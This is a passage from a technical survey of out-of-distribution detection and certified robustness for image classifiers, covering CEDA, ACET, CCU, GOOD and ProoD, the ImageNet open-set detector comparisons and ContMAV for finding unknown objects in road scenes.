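The losses described so far control the output only on or near the background examples used in training. An input may lie much further from the data than any of these examples, or someone may alter an unknown input to make the classifier accept it. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that for nearly every standard network, multiplying almost any input by ever larger numbers, which moves it far from the data, pushes the classifier's confidence toward 1.

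### Linear regions

A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions, one for each pattern of active units. Within a region, no unit switches between zero and a positive output, so the logits are z = Vx + a, where V and a are fixed.

Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can never return to it. Because there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them for good. There, the gap between the logits of classes k and l is:

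$$z_k - z_l = \alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (a_k - a_l)$$

Here v_k is the row of V for class k. The first term grows with α and the second does not, so the margin between the class with the largest v_k · x and the others grows without limit.

Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits grows by 0.1 per unit of scale. At scale 100 the gap is 10 and the confidence is about 0.99995. If the biases favour the other class by 3, the gap is 7 and the confidence is still 0.9991. At scale 200 the confidence exceeds 0.9999999 even with those biases, so they no longer matter, although they determine the output when features vanish.

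The theorem's only restriction on the weights is that no region's V has two identical rows, a condition Hein and colleagues consider very weak. Training on more background examples therefore does not by itself prevent the problem. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 does not prevent it either, since the input then only has to be ten times larger. Multiplying the probability by the feature magnitude, as Dhamija and colleagues did, makes the problem worse, because the features grow along with the logits. The theorem covers networks with batch normalisation, which is linear at test time, but not networks with layer normalisation, which is nonlinear.

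### Scaled inputs and real images

This result is compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar images produce weaker signals in the later layers and outputs closer to a constant, because the two concern different inputs. The theorem lets the input grow without bound, whereas Kang and colleagues tested ordinary images, whose pixel values are bounded, and their theory assumes inputs of length at most 1. In the example above, the confidence at scale 1 is only 0.52 if the constants are equal. If the network barely responds to a direction, its output along that direction can therefore be nearly uniform for a real image and confident at scale 100. Kang and colleagues also report an exception to their trend for adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to change the output.

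Sometimes a small scaling factor is enough to make a network highly confident. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a plain MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. They then clipped the pixels back to the valid range, and the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images. These images are valid but strange, since for CIFAR-10, clipping at the median factor sets about seven eighths of the pixel values to full brightness.

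### Training on noise and on the worst nearby point

Hein and colleagues proposed two training methods for images. The first, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), uses noise as the background and penalises the log of the largest class probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\left[-\log p_y\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{noise}}\left[\max_c \log p_c(x)\right]$$

The second term is lowest when the output is uniform, so it has the same optimum as the uniform-target loss. Like entropy maximisation, it corrects confident errors only weakly, because its gradient on the top logit is 1 minus the top probability.

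The second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), replaces the confidence at each noise image with the highest confidence nearby:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\left[-\log p_y\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{noise}}\left[\max_{\|u-x\|_\infty \leq \epsilon}\; \max_c \log p_c(u)\right]$$

The condition under the first maximum allows every pixel to change by up to ε, which Hein and colleagues set to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An exact search over all such images is infeasible, so they used projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step computes how the network's confidence depends on each pixel, changes the pixels to raise that confidence, and clips any change larger than ε. After 40 steps of 0.0075, just enough to move a pixel by 0.3, the network trains on the resulting image.

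Half of each training batch was noise. To make it, they scrambled the pixels of training images or drew pixels at random, then blurred the result and restored its contrast. At test time they attacked new noise images with 200 steps instead of 40. The average top probability was:

| Known classes | Test inputs | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.752 |
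| | Attacked noise | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 images | 0.732 | 0.551 | 0.435 |
| | Attacked noise | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.101 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| | CIFAR-100 images | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| | Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| | Attacked noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

On CIFAR-10, CEDA gives a uniform output on noise but is nearly certain of a class when the noise is slightly altered. A low loss on background examples is therefore little evidence of how the network behaves at nearby points. ACET largely removes this weakness and barely changes accuracy, with a CIFAR-10 test error of 8.44% compared with 8.87% for the plain network. It also lowers the average confidence on attacked CIFAR-10 test images from 1.000 to 0.633, although the only attacked inputs in its training were noise.

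Neither method helps a CIFAR-10 network with CIFAR-100 images, presumably because noise is so easy to tell from photographs that the network learns little beyond that distinction. The theorem still applies. With ACET, the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

PGD can find a nearby image on which the classifier is confident, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The same research group therefore looked for upper bounds on the confidence that hold for every nearby image.

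### CCU: a certificate far from the data

Hein and colleagues also proved that networks whose logits are sums of bell-shaped functions centred on the training examples do give nearly uniform outputs far from the data. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) used this property to correct an ordinary classifier. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), builds the ideal output of Outlier Exposure into the model. Each class probability is again q times the classifier's own probability plus (1 − q)/C, where q is the probability that the input is known.

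The value of q depends on the densities of known and background images, with the background density weighted by λ. A separate mixture of 100 Gaussians estimates each density. Training keeps every background Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest Gaussian for known images. Narrower Gaussians fall off faster, so q approaches zero far from the data, and the output approaches uniform regardless of the classifier's prediction.

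Suppose that both mixtures are single one-dimensional Gaussians with the same centre, and that the standard deviation is 1 for the known mixture and 2 for the background. At a distance of 4 from the centre, the known density is about 0.005 times the background density. With λ = 1 and ten classes, the final probability there is only 10.4%, even if the classifier is 100% confident.

CCU provides two certificates. One gives a distance from the training data beyond which no class probability exceeds 1/C by more than a chosen fraction. The other covers a ball around any given point. It assumes the least favourable position in the ball, with every known centre as close as possible and every background centre as far away as possible. If b is the resulting ratio of the two densities, every class probability in the ball satisfies:

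$$p_k \leq \frac{1}{C}\cdot\frac{1 + Cb/\lambda}{1 + b/\lambda}$$

For ten classes and λ = 1, keeping the confidence below 11% requires a background density about 89 times the known one.

Meinke and Hein used PGD to search the largest such ball around each of 200 noise images for images that received high confidence. A search succeeded if it found an image with confidence above the median for known images. All 200 searches succeeded against Outlier Exposure on each of five datasets, including CIFAR-10, where its AUROC on unaltered noise was 0.988. At most 3.5% succeeded against ACET. None succeeded against CCU, which was guaranteed because the test used only regions that CCU had certified.

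Test error was slightly higher than a plain network's on CIFAR-10 (5.8% compared with 5.6%), and the gap was larger on CIFAR-100 (25.9% compared with 23.3%). On unaltered images, the method detected out-of-distribution inputs about as well as Outlier Exposure. But a mixture of Gaussians is a crude model of photographs, so the certificates are useful around noise and not around real images of other objects.

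### GOOD: a certificate around real images

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, obtained bounds around real images from the network itself. Their method, Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection (GOOD), uses interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of values each pixel can take and calculates the range of every unit, layer by layer.

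Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its largest possible value combines the highest x₁ with the lowest x₂, which gives 1.9, and its smallest is 0.9. The next layer takes this range as input. The calculation is fast, but it treats the units as varying independently, so the ranges can become much too wide in a deep network.

At the last layer, GOOD calculates an upper bound on the difference between every pair of logits. If A is the largest of these bounds, no class probability can exceed e^A/C anywhere within the permitted changes. With ten classes and A = 0.5, the limit is 16.5%. The loss on a background example is:

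$$L_{\text{GOOD}} = \log\left(1 + \frac{A^2}{2}\right)$$

The loss is zero only when the bounds guarantee that the logits are equal over the whole neighbourhood, so it extends the uniform target from a single input to the region around it. The logarithm keeps the loss manageable early in training, when A is very large.

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the digit network with Tiny Images as background and allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Its average confidence on handwritten letters, which it had never seen, was 27.1%, compared with 87.9% for Outlier Exposure. AUROC on letters rose from 0.927 to 0.990, while digit accuracy fell from 99.4% to 98.7%. In experiments by Dhamija and colleagues, using photographs as background had not helped with letters, so requiring uniform outputs over a large neighbourhood of each background image may partly compensate for the difference between those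 images and the unknown inputs.

In the tests of GOOD under attack, an attacker altered every unknown image to maximise the classifier's confidence, while the known images stayed unchanged. The AUROC measured under an actual attack is optimistic because a stronger attack might exist, whereas the certificate gives a guaranteed minimum. For a house-number classifier tested on CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 0.03, GOOD guaranteed an AUROC of 0.981, and its accuracy was slightly higher than the plain network's. For the handwritten letters, the guaranteed AUROC was only 0.033, despite excellent results without an attack.

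CIFAR-10 was harder because Tiny Images still contained pictures of CIFAR-10's classes. Applying the bound to all background images reduced the ordinary AUROC on CIFAR-100 images to 0.700, below the plain network's 0.843. Applying it only to the easiest 80% of each batch raised the AUROC to 0.856 and guaranteed at least 0.423 under changes of up to 0.01. Accuracy was 90.1%, the same as for a plain network of this design, but standard networks reach about 95%. GOOD needs a shallow network to keep its bounds tight, and later attempts to train it on CIFAR-100 gave accuracies below 25%.

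### ProoD: a separate certified detector

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided this restriction by certifying a separate network. Their method, ProoD, combines the class probabilities and q as CCU does, but estimates q with a small five-layer network. They train this network first, using interval bounds on the background images. They then freeze its weights and train an ordinary classifier with the Outlier Exposure loss on the combined output.

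Whatever the classifier does, its class probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the combined output satisfies:

$$p_k \leq \frac{1}{C} + \frac{C-1}{C}\,\max q$$

With ten classes and a certified limit of 0.2 on q, the confidence cannot exceed 28%. On unaltered background images, the classifier's own output is already nearly uniform. An attack can make the classifier confident, but the limit on q still holds.

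ProoD also reverses the mechanism behind the ReLU theorem. The small network's last layer multiplies ReLU features, which are never negative, by weights that are all negative. As an input grows, these features generally grow and push q toward zero, so the combined output approaches uniform. The proof requires at least one feature to keep growing, which was true in every case Meinke and colleagues checked.

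They noticed that GOOD networks also had low confidence far from the data, though without a guarantee. In every distant region they examined, all the units before the last layer were inactive, so the logits were constant and every row of V was zero. The ReLU theorem makes an exception for identical rows, which Hein and colleagues thought hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

The small network often gives known images a low q as well. To correct this, Meinke and colleagues add a constant Δ to its output, which multiplies the odds of "known" by e^Δ. On CIFAR-10 they chose Δ = 3, a factor of about 20. This raises a q of 0.5 to 0.95, but it also raises a certified limit on q from 0.2 to 0.83, and the limit on the confidence from 28% to 85%. Good detection of ordinary images therefore requires a weaker certificate.

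Their comparison on CIFAR-10 used OpenImages as background, CIFAR-100 images as unknown inputs and changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, which are barely visible. It includes ATOM, which trains a background class on attacked images:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.01% | 0.900 | below 0.01 | 0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.91% | 0.911 | below 0.01 | 0 |
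| ACET | 93.43% | 0.860 | 0.040 | 0 |
| ATOM | 93.63% | 0.783 | 0.217 | 0 |
| GOOD, 80% | 87.39% | 0.767 | 0.571 | 0.471 |
| ProoD | 94.99% | 0.898 | 0.468 | 0.461 |

Ordinary uniform-target training offers essentially no protection under attack. ProoD keeps nearly all of its accuracy and its detection performance on unattacked inputs. Its guaranteed detection performance is almost as high as its measured performance under the strongest attack, so the bounds are tight. A developer can also attach ProoD's small network to an existing Outlier Exposure classifier without retraining the classifier, which gives a guarantee of 0.447.

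These guarantees are still modest. ProoD's guarantee exceeds 0.5, the value for random scores, on some unknown datasets and reaches 0.674 for aircraft when the known classes are animals. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, it is at most 0.225 on the four main test sets. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known CIFAR-10 images, attacks made ProoD accept 99.7% of the CIFAR-100 images and Outlier Exposure accept 99.9%.

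The weak results for ACET and ATOM contradict earlier claims of near-perfect robustness. Meinke and colleagues tested published models that were supposed to withstand changes of 8/255 (about 0.031) and broke most of them with changes of 0.01. They point out that a network trained for uniform outputs can give constant output around a background image. The gradient is then zero and PGD cannot move, even if an image the network classifies confidently lies nearby. They therefore started their attacks from several points and included a method that needs no gradients.

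### Attacks on known images as well

CCU, GOOD and ProoD defend only against altered unknown images. Meinke and colleagues justify this by arguing that defending known images usually lowers accuracy, and that some altered images of a known class are so atypical that rejecting them is reasonable. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) consider attacks on both known and unknown images. An attacker who alters a car's camera feed might hide fog that should make the car slow down, or make the car reject an ordinary road sign.

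An earlier method, ALOE, extends the uniform-target loss to this setting by using the worst nearby image in both terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\left[\max_{\delta}\, -\log p_y(x+\delta)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{background}}\left[\max_{\delta}\, L_U(x+\delta)\right]$$

Here δ is the permitted change and L_U is the uniform-target loss. The first term no longer contains the unaltered known image, which may be one reason such training lowers ordinary accuracy. HALO adapts TRADES, which has separate terms for accuracy on normal images and stability under attack, so a developer can adjust the balance between them. HALO also trains on more strongly altered images, labelled by an ordinary network, to stop the classifier from becoming stable over too wide an area.

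On the OpenOOD datasets, Lyons Keenan and colleagues report an average AUROC 3.15 percentage points higher than the next best robust method's without an attack. The gain was 6.79 points when they attacked unknown images, 8.99 when they attacked known ones and 5.44 when they attacked both. They tested robustness with attacks and did not certify it, so the experience with ACET and ATOM is a reason for caution. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) notes that robust training with background examples depends heavily on the quality of those examples and may further reduce performance on the known classes.

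*RODEO* (2025) generates its background examples. Without adversarial training, its AUROC in two out-of-distribution tests was 0.830 and 0.712, and a PGD attack of 1,000 steps reduced both to zero. Adversarial training raised AUROC under attack to 0.378 and 0.290 but lowered AUROC without an attack to 0.756 and 0.615.

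## Adding post-processing detectors in the ImageNet open-set comparison

A network trained with any loss still needs a score for deciding which inputs to accept. Most of the experiments so far used MSP, but other detectors compute a score from a trained network's logits or features. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor, Suter and Günther tested whether such detectors work better on a network trained toward uniform outputs. They combined three training methods with five detectors on ImageNet photographs.

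### The three protocols

Palechor and colleagues had already designed three test protocols by dividing ImageNet's classes according to WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree (a beagle is a hunting dog, which is a dog, and so on):

| Protocol | Known classes | Background classes | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 breeds of dog | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 classes that are not animals |
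| 2 | 30 breeds of hunting dog | 31 other breeds of hunting dog | 55 other four-legged animals |
| 3 | 151 animals, plants and objects | 97 from the same broad groups | 164 from the same broad groups |

In protocols 1 and 2, the background classes are more similar to the known classes than the unknown classes are. The unknown classes in protocol 1 have little in common with dogs, whereas those in protocol 2 share features such as fur with them. In protocol 3, an unknown class may be closely related to a known one. Protocol 3 is the hardest for rejection but the easiest for ordinary classification, because its known classes differ more from one another than dog breeds do.

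Bisgin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in three ways on each protocol. The plain network used cross-entropy on the known classes only, the second had a background class, and the third used the Entropic Open-Set loss, which gives background images a uniform target. The test included new images of the background classes and images of the unknown classes, with 50 images per class.

### The five detectors

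Two of the detectors need no further training: MSP, and the maximum logit, which skips the softmax step. The other three are more elaborate.

For each class, OpenMax averages the feature vectors of the correctly classified training images and measures the cosine distance from this mean to each of those vectors. It then fits a Weibull distribution, often used to model extreme values, to the largest distances. At test time, it uses these distributions to adjust the highest logits and add a logit for "unknown", then applies softmax.

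The Extreme Value Machine (EVM) uses distances between classes instead. For each training image, it fits a Weibull distribution to the smallest cosine distances to images of other classes. This distribution gives the probability that a new image is close enough to the training image to belong to the same class. The score for a class is the highest probability across its training images.

PROSER (Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition) fine-tunes the network with an extra output for "unknown". It makes its own background examples by blending the intermediate features of two images from different classes. The extra output is the largest of several logits, so unknown images do not all have to lie in one region of feature space, as they do with an ordinary background class. Bisgin and colleagues rewrote the published code, partly because it could blend two images of the same class.

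The settings of these three detectors were chosen on validation images of known and background classes, from 96 combinations for OpenMax and 80 for EVM. Background images therefore helped tune these detectors even when the network was not trained on them.

### Classes seen and unseen in training

With MSP as the score, the AUROC of the three networks was:

| Protocol | Test images | Plain | Background class | Entropic Open-Set |
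|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Background classes | 0.781 | 0.957 | 0.993 |
| | Unknown classes | 0.881 | 0.888 | 0.966 |
| 2 | Background classes | 0.702 | 0.865 | 0.918 |
| | Unknown classes | 0.773 | 0.762 | 0.818 |
| 3 | Background classes | 0.736 | 0.839 | 0.912 |
| | Unknown classes | 0.801 | 0.810 | 0.834 |

On the background classes, Entropic Open-Set reduces the share of wrongly ranked pairs (1 minus AUROC) by 97% in protocol 1, 72% in protocol 2 and 67% in protocol 3. On the unknown classes, the reductions are 71%, 20% and 17%. Most of the improvement in rejection in protocols 2 and 3 is therefore limited to the classes in the training set.

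The results for protocol 2 may seem surprising, because background examples close to the known classes are supposed to be the most useful. A plausible explanation is that the network can separate two sets of hunting dogs only by breed-specific details, which are of little use for rejecting a bear. In protocol 1, the background teaches a broader distinction between dogs and other animals, which also excludes vehicles and food. Another possible explanation is that protocol 2 has only about a quarter as many known training images as protocol 1. Bisgin and colleagues did not test either explanation.

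### Which detectors gain from uniform targets

The results for all 15 combinations on the unknown classes are below. A dash means that no threshold reached an FPR of 1%, because too many unknown images had the highest possible score.

| Protocol | Detector | AUROC, plain | AUROC, background class | AUROC, Entropic Open-Set | CCR at 1% FPR, plain | CCR at 1% FPR, background class | CCR at 1% FPR, Entropic Open-Set |
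|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MSP | 0.881 | 0.888 | 0.966 | 0.319 | 0.365 | 0.408 |
| | Maximum logit | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.979 | 0.503 | 0.480 | 0.496 |
| | OpenMax | 0.920 | 0.915 | 0.954 | 0.554 | 0.555 | 0.586 |
| | EVM | 0.916 | 0.865 | 0.919 | 0.307 | 0.204 | 0.031 |
| | PROSER | 0.880 | 0.801 | 0.959 | – | 0.257 | 0.493 |
| 2 | MSP | 0.773 | 0.762 | 0.818 | 0.189 | 0.147 | 0.231 |
| | Maximum logit | 0.852 | 0.821 | 0.829 | 0.280 | 0.161 | 0.266 |
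| | OpenMax | 0.759 | 0.798 | 0.827 | 0.173 | 0.205 | 0.265 |
| | EVM | 0.820 | 0.828 | 0.792 | 0.189 | 0.203 | – |
| | PROSER | 0.798 | 0.770 | 0.830 | 0.223 | 0.160 | 0.287 |
| 3 | MSP | 0.801 | 0.810 | 0.834 | – | 0.241 | 0.294 |
| | Maximum logit | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.834 | 0.211 | 0.238 | 0.255 |
| | OpenMax | 0.810 | 0.813 | 0.815 | – | 0.238 | 0.291 |
| | EVM | 0.815 | 0.817 | 0.828 | 0.182 | 0.195 | – |
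| | PROSER | 0.795 | 0.797 | 0.830 | 0.246 | 0.273 | 0.255 |

OpenMax and PROSER do better on the Entropic Open-Set network than on the plain one in all three protocols, although OpenMax's AUROC barely changes in protocol 3. Bisgin and colleagues suggest that the Entropic Open-Set loss gathers background examples near the centre of feature space, which gives PROSER a good starting point for its blended examples.

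Once the network has had this training, these detectors improve on MSP mainly when the unknown inputs are unlike the known classes. In protocol 1, OpenMax raises CCR at an FPR of 1% from MSP's 0.408 to 0.586, and PROSER raises it to 0.493, but both slightly lower AUROC. The gains are smaller in protocol 2. In protocol 3, OpenMax makes almost no difference and PROSER lowers CCR from 0.294 to 0.255.

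### Why EVM fails at strict thresholds

EVM's CCR at an FPR of 1% in protocol 1 falls from 0.307 on the plain network to 0.031 on the Entropic Open-Set network. Its AUROC hardly changes, and its CCR at an FPR of 10% rises from 0.589 to 0.604. This drop at 1% must come from a small number of unknown images with very high scores, since 83 of the 8,300 are enough to reach an FPR of 1%.

Bisgin and colleagues point out that EVM uses the distances between known classes to predict how unknown images will behave, and that settings tuned on background images may not suit unknown ones. But the CCR at an FPR of 1% also falls on the background classes, from 0.238 to 0.176, so poor tuning for unknown images cannot be the whole explanation.

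The cosine distance may be another cause, though this is an inference, not a finding of the paper. The Entropic Open-Set loss tends to shorten the feature vectors of unknown inputs, and the cosine distance ignores length. Suppose a network has two features and two classes, and each logit equals one feature. The feature vectors (10, 1) and (0.1, 0.01) point in the same direction, so EVM gives them the same score, while MSP gives the first a probability of 0.9999 and the second 0.52. EVM also takes the highest estimate from any training image, so a short vector needs to point in nearly the same direction as only one of them to get a high score.

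OpenMax also uses the cosine distance, but it adjusts the network's logits instead of replacing them. If a short feature vector produces small, nearly equal logits, the probabilities are still low after the adjustment. This may be why the training helps OpenMax but not EVM.

### The maximum logit on a plain network

The maximum logit gains little from training with uniform targets. In protocol 1 its AUROC on unknown classes rises from 0.969 to 0.979, but in protocol 2 it falls from 0.852 to 0.829.

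Replacing MSP with the maximum logit, without any retraining or background images, raises the plain network's AUROC on unknown classes from 0.881 to 0.969 in protocol 1, from 0.773 to 0.852 in protocol 2 and from 0.801 to 0.836 in protocol 3. All three maximum-logit results are higher than those of the Entropic Open-Set network with MSP. The gains from changing the score and changing the loss probably overlap, because the maximum logit already uses the difference in feature length that the loss is meant to increase.

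The maximum logit compares better with other methods on AUROC than on CCR, which is one of the paper's main arguments against relying on AUROC. In every protocol, the maximum logit with one of the three networks gives the highest AUROC on unknown classes, but it never gives the highest CCR at an FPR of 1%. In protocol 3, the plain network's CCR at that rate is 0.211 with the maximum logit, compared with 0.294 for Entropic Open-Set with MSP, so uniform targets still have an advantage there. In protocol 2, the best combination, Entropic Open-Set with PROSER, reaches 0.287, compared with 0.280 for the plain network with the maximum logit. That is a difference of 11 of the 1,500 known images, which means little because the tables don't include variation between training runs.

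### A follow-up reverses the ranking

Bisgin and colleagues concluded that a background class was almost always worse than Entropic Open-Set. But the two methods weighted background images differently. In protocol 1, the class weights in the background-class network made a background image count about a seventieth as much as a photograph of a dog. The Entropic Open-Set loss counted the two equally. They acknowledge this difference, which makes it hard to tell whether the form of the target explains the result.

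Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) used the same protocols in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* to compare a background class trained with ordinary cross-entropy with Outlier Exposure and the Objectosphere loss. They also changed the optimiser and other training settings. With these changes, the plain network's accuracy in protocol 1 rose from 67.8% to 77.4% and its AUROC with MSP rose from 0.881 to 0.953, so part of the earlier gain from background training had come from a weak baseline.

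They added two detectors that use feature length. PostMax divides the logits by the length of the feature vector (plus one, in this version) before fitting a statistical model to the largest result. GHOST comes from Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, who criticise OpenMax and EVM because a single mislabelled image can dominate a Weibull fit and because both require a choice of distance. For each class, GHOST instead stores the mean and standard deviation of every feature. It adds up how many standard deviations each feature of a new image lies from the mean of the predicted class, and divides the top logit by this sum. AUROC on the unknown classes was:

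| Protocol | Training | MSP | Maximum logit | PostMax | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Plain | 0.801 | 0.878 | 0.882 | 0.889 |
| | Background class | 0.845 | 0.892 | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| | Outlier Exposure | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.859 | 0.859 |
| | Objectosphere | 0.851 | 0.859 | 0.858 | 0.860 |
| 3 | Plain | 0.864 | 0.877 | 0.887 | 0.886 |
| | Background class | 0.865 | 0.885 | 0.895 | 0.894 |
| | Outlier Exposure | 0.875 | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.878 |
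| | Objectosphere | 0.878 | 0.876 | 0.863 | 0.884 |

The networks trained toward uniform outputs still match or beat the background-class network with MSP, but they do worse than both the background-class network and the plain one with the other three detectors. This repeats the 2024 result for the maximum logit in protocol 2 under different training settings. A transformer network tested on protocol 2 showed broadly the same pattern.

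Van den Bergh and colleagues attribute the decline to what they call magnitude collapse. When background images closely resemble a known class, shortening their feature vectors also shortens those of the known class, and a detector that relies on length then rejects images of that class. In protocol 3, differences in average feature length between the known classes accounted for up to 38% of the variation in their CCR. Training with a background class tends to shorten the vectors less, because the network can give a class, including background, a probability near 1 only if the feature vectors are reasonably long.

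The paper reproduces the problem with handwritten digits as the known classes and the letters a to m as background. The letters i and l look much like the digit 1. Depending on the detector, the CCR for the digit 1 ranged from 94.1% to 97.6% for the plain network, 65.7% to 86.6% for Outlier Exposure, and 58.1% to 88.7% for Objectosphere. The paper says that the background class method avoided this damage, but its table shows a range of 67.0% to 94.8% for that method. Any method will lose some accuracy here, as it will with handwritten zeros and the letter O.

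The advantage of the background class also shrinks when the threshold has to be fixed in advance. Van den Bergh and colleagues chose a threshold on validation data and measured the share of all test images that were either known and correctly classified or unknown and rejected. In protocol 2 with MSP, the background-class network had the higher AUROC, but its share was only 65.2%, compared with 76.4% for the plain network. This is probably because the validation data contained background images but no unknown ones. The background-class network had learned to reject those background images, so a lenient threshold worked well in validation but admitted too many unknown images in testing. With GHOST, the plain network still led slightly, 80.0% to 79.0%.

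These difficulties did not appear on a small benchmark with four CIFAR-10 classes as the known classes and 50 CIFAR-100 classes as background. There, all three kinds of background training raised AUROC with MSP from 0.916 to about 0.98.

### LogitGap on networks trained with outliers

Another option is a score that measures how uneven the logits are, since unevenness is what uniform targets reduce. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose LogitGap, the difference between the largest logit and the average of the others:

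$$S_{\text{gap}} = z_{\max} - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c \neq c_{\max}} z_c = \frac{C}{C-1}\left(z_{\max} - \bar{z}\right)$$

Here c_max is the class with the largest logit and z̄ is the mean of all C logits. The logits (3, 1, −1) have a LogitGap of 3, and equal logits have a LogitGap of 0 whatever their value. The second form is close to the uniform-target loss, which has logsumexp in place of the largest logit. Unlike MSP, LogitGap keeps growing when the top probability is already close to 1, so it can still rank images that the classifier is confident about. A variant uses only the N largest logits, because the smallest ones differ little between known and unknown inputs.

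Liang and colleagues prove that LogitGap has an FPR no higher than that of softmax scoring if the softmax temperature exceeds 2(C − 1). With ten classes, the temperature would have to be above 18, whereas ordinary MSP uses a temperature of 1. The theorem therefore does not cover the usual comparison, and the case for the score depends on experiments. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, average FPR95 over six datasets was:

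| Training | MSP | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.17% | 34.91% |
| Outlier Exposure | 14.90% | 14.52% |
| MixOE | 39.52% | 31.23% |

Outlier Exposure gains very little, and its FPR95 rises slightly on two of the six datasets. Training may already have separated most images so well that LogitGap and MSP rank them in nearly the same order. MixOE gains much more. Its blended targets train the network to output intermediate levels of confidence, and LogitGap may rank images at those levels better than MSP does.

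These gains may not carry over to the ImageNet protocols. Like the maximum logit, LogitGap generally shrinks as the feature vector gets shorter. If background training shortens the features of known classes that resemble the background, LogitGap would probably reject some of their images too.

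## Adding contrastive losses to find unknown objects in road scenes

A street photograph contains many objects, so a driving system needs more than one label per image. Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel. Anomaly segmentation also flags pixels that belong to no known class, such as those of a sofa lying on the road. The same task applies to data from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures its surroundings as a cloud of 3D points, except that points are labeled instead of pixels.

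In *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity*, Sodano, Magistri and colleagues (2024) presented ContMAV, a system for finding unknown objects in road scenes. It combines the magnitude terms of the Objectosphere loss with a contrastive loss, which gives each known class its own direction in feature space. Several later systems copy this combination. They all leave out the other part of Objectosphere, the uniform target, and most of them use the length of a pixel's feature vector directly as an anomaly score. These systems therefore no longer rely mainly on near-uniform class probabilities to detect unknown objects.

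### Background examples from unlabelled regions

Street datasets often contain their own background examples. Cityscapes, a standard collection of street photographs, has 19 classes for evaluation, and its annotators marked many other things as "void". Ordinary training ignores these pixels, but ContMAV shrinks their feature vectors. This requires no additional images, though it would not work on a dataset where every pixel has a known label.

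The drawback is that void regions may contain objects that a benchmark later counts as unknown. Cityscapes has no class for garbage bins or parking meters, for example, but both appear in its void regions. Once a network has trained on these regions as background, such objects are no longer unknown to it. In *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026) similarly criticise CODA, a dataset that selects unlabelled objects as anomalies even though some may appear in the training data.

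In *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation*, Sodano, Magistri and colleagues (2024) labelled 58 categories of objects outside the Cityscapes classes in PANIC, a benchmark of 800 street images from Bonn. The validation set contains categories that also occur in the void regions of Cityscapes, while the test set contains categories absent from the training images, such as electric scooters and forklifts.

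### Two decoders and a combined score

ContMAV has one encoder, which extracts features from the image, and two decoders, each of which turns them into a vector for every pixel. The semantic decoder produces ordinary logits and learns from cross-entropy. It also stores the mean and variance of each class's logits over the pixels it labels correctly, and an extra loss pulls every pixel toward the mean of its class from the previous epoch. At test time, its anomaly score is:

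$$s_{\text{sem}} = 1 - \max_k \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{d}\frac{(z_d - \mu_{k,d})^2}{\sigma_{k,d}^2}\right)$$

Here μ and σ² are the stored mean and variance of logit d for class k. The score is 0 for a pixel whose logits equal a class mean and approaches 1 for pixels whose logits are far from every class mean.

The contrastive decoder has two losses. The contrastive loss works on class averages. If f̄ₖ is the average vector of class k in the current image and μ̄ₖ is the class's mean from the previous epoch, rescaled to length 1, the loss is:

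$$L_{\text{cont}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{C}\log\frac{e^{\bar{f}_k\cdot\bar{\mu}_k/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{C}e^{\bar{f}_k\cdot\bar{\mu}_i/\tau}}$$

This loss is a cross-entropy whose logits are similarities divided by a temperature τ of 0.1. Suppose there are two classes, and the average car vector has a similarity of 0.9 with the stored car mean and 0.5 with the truck mean. The logits are then 9 and 5, and the car's part of the loss is 0.018. If both similarities were 0.7, it would be 0.69.

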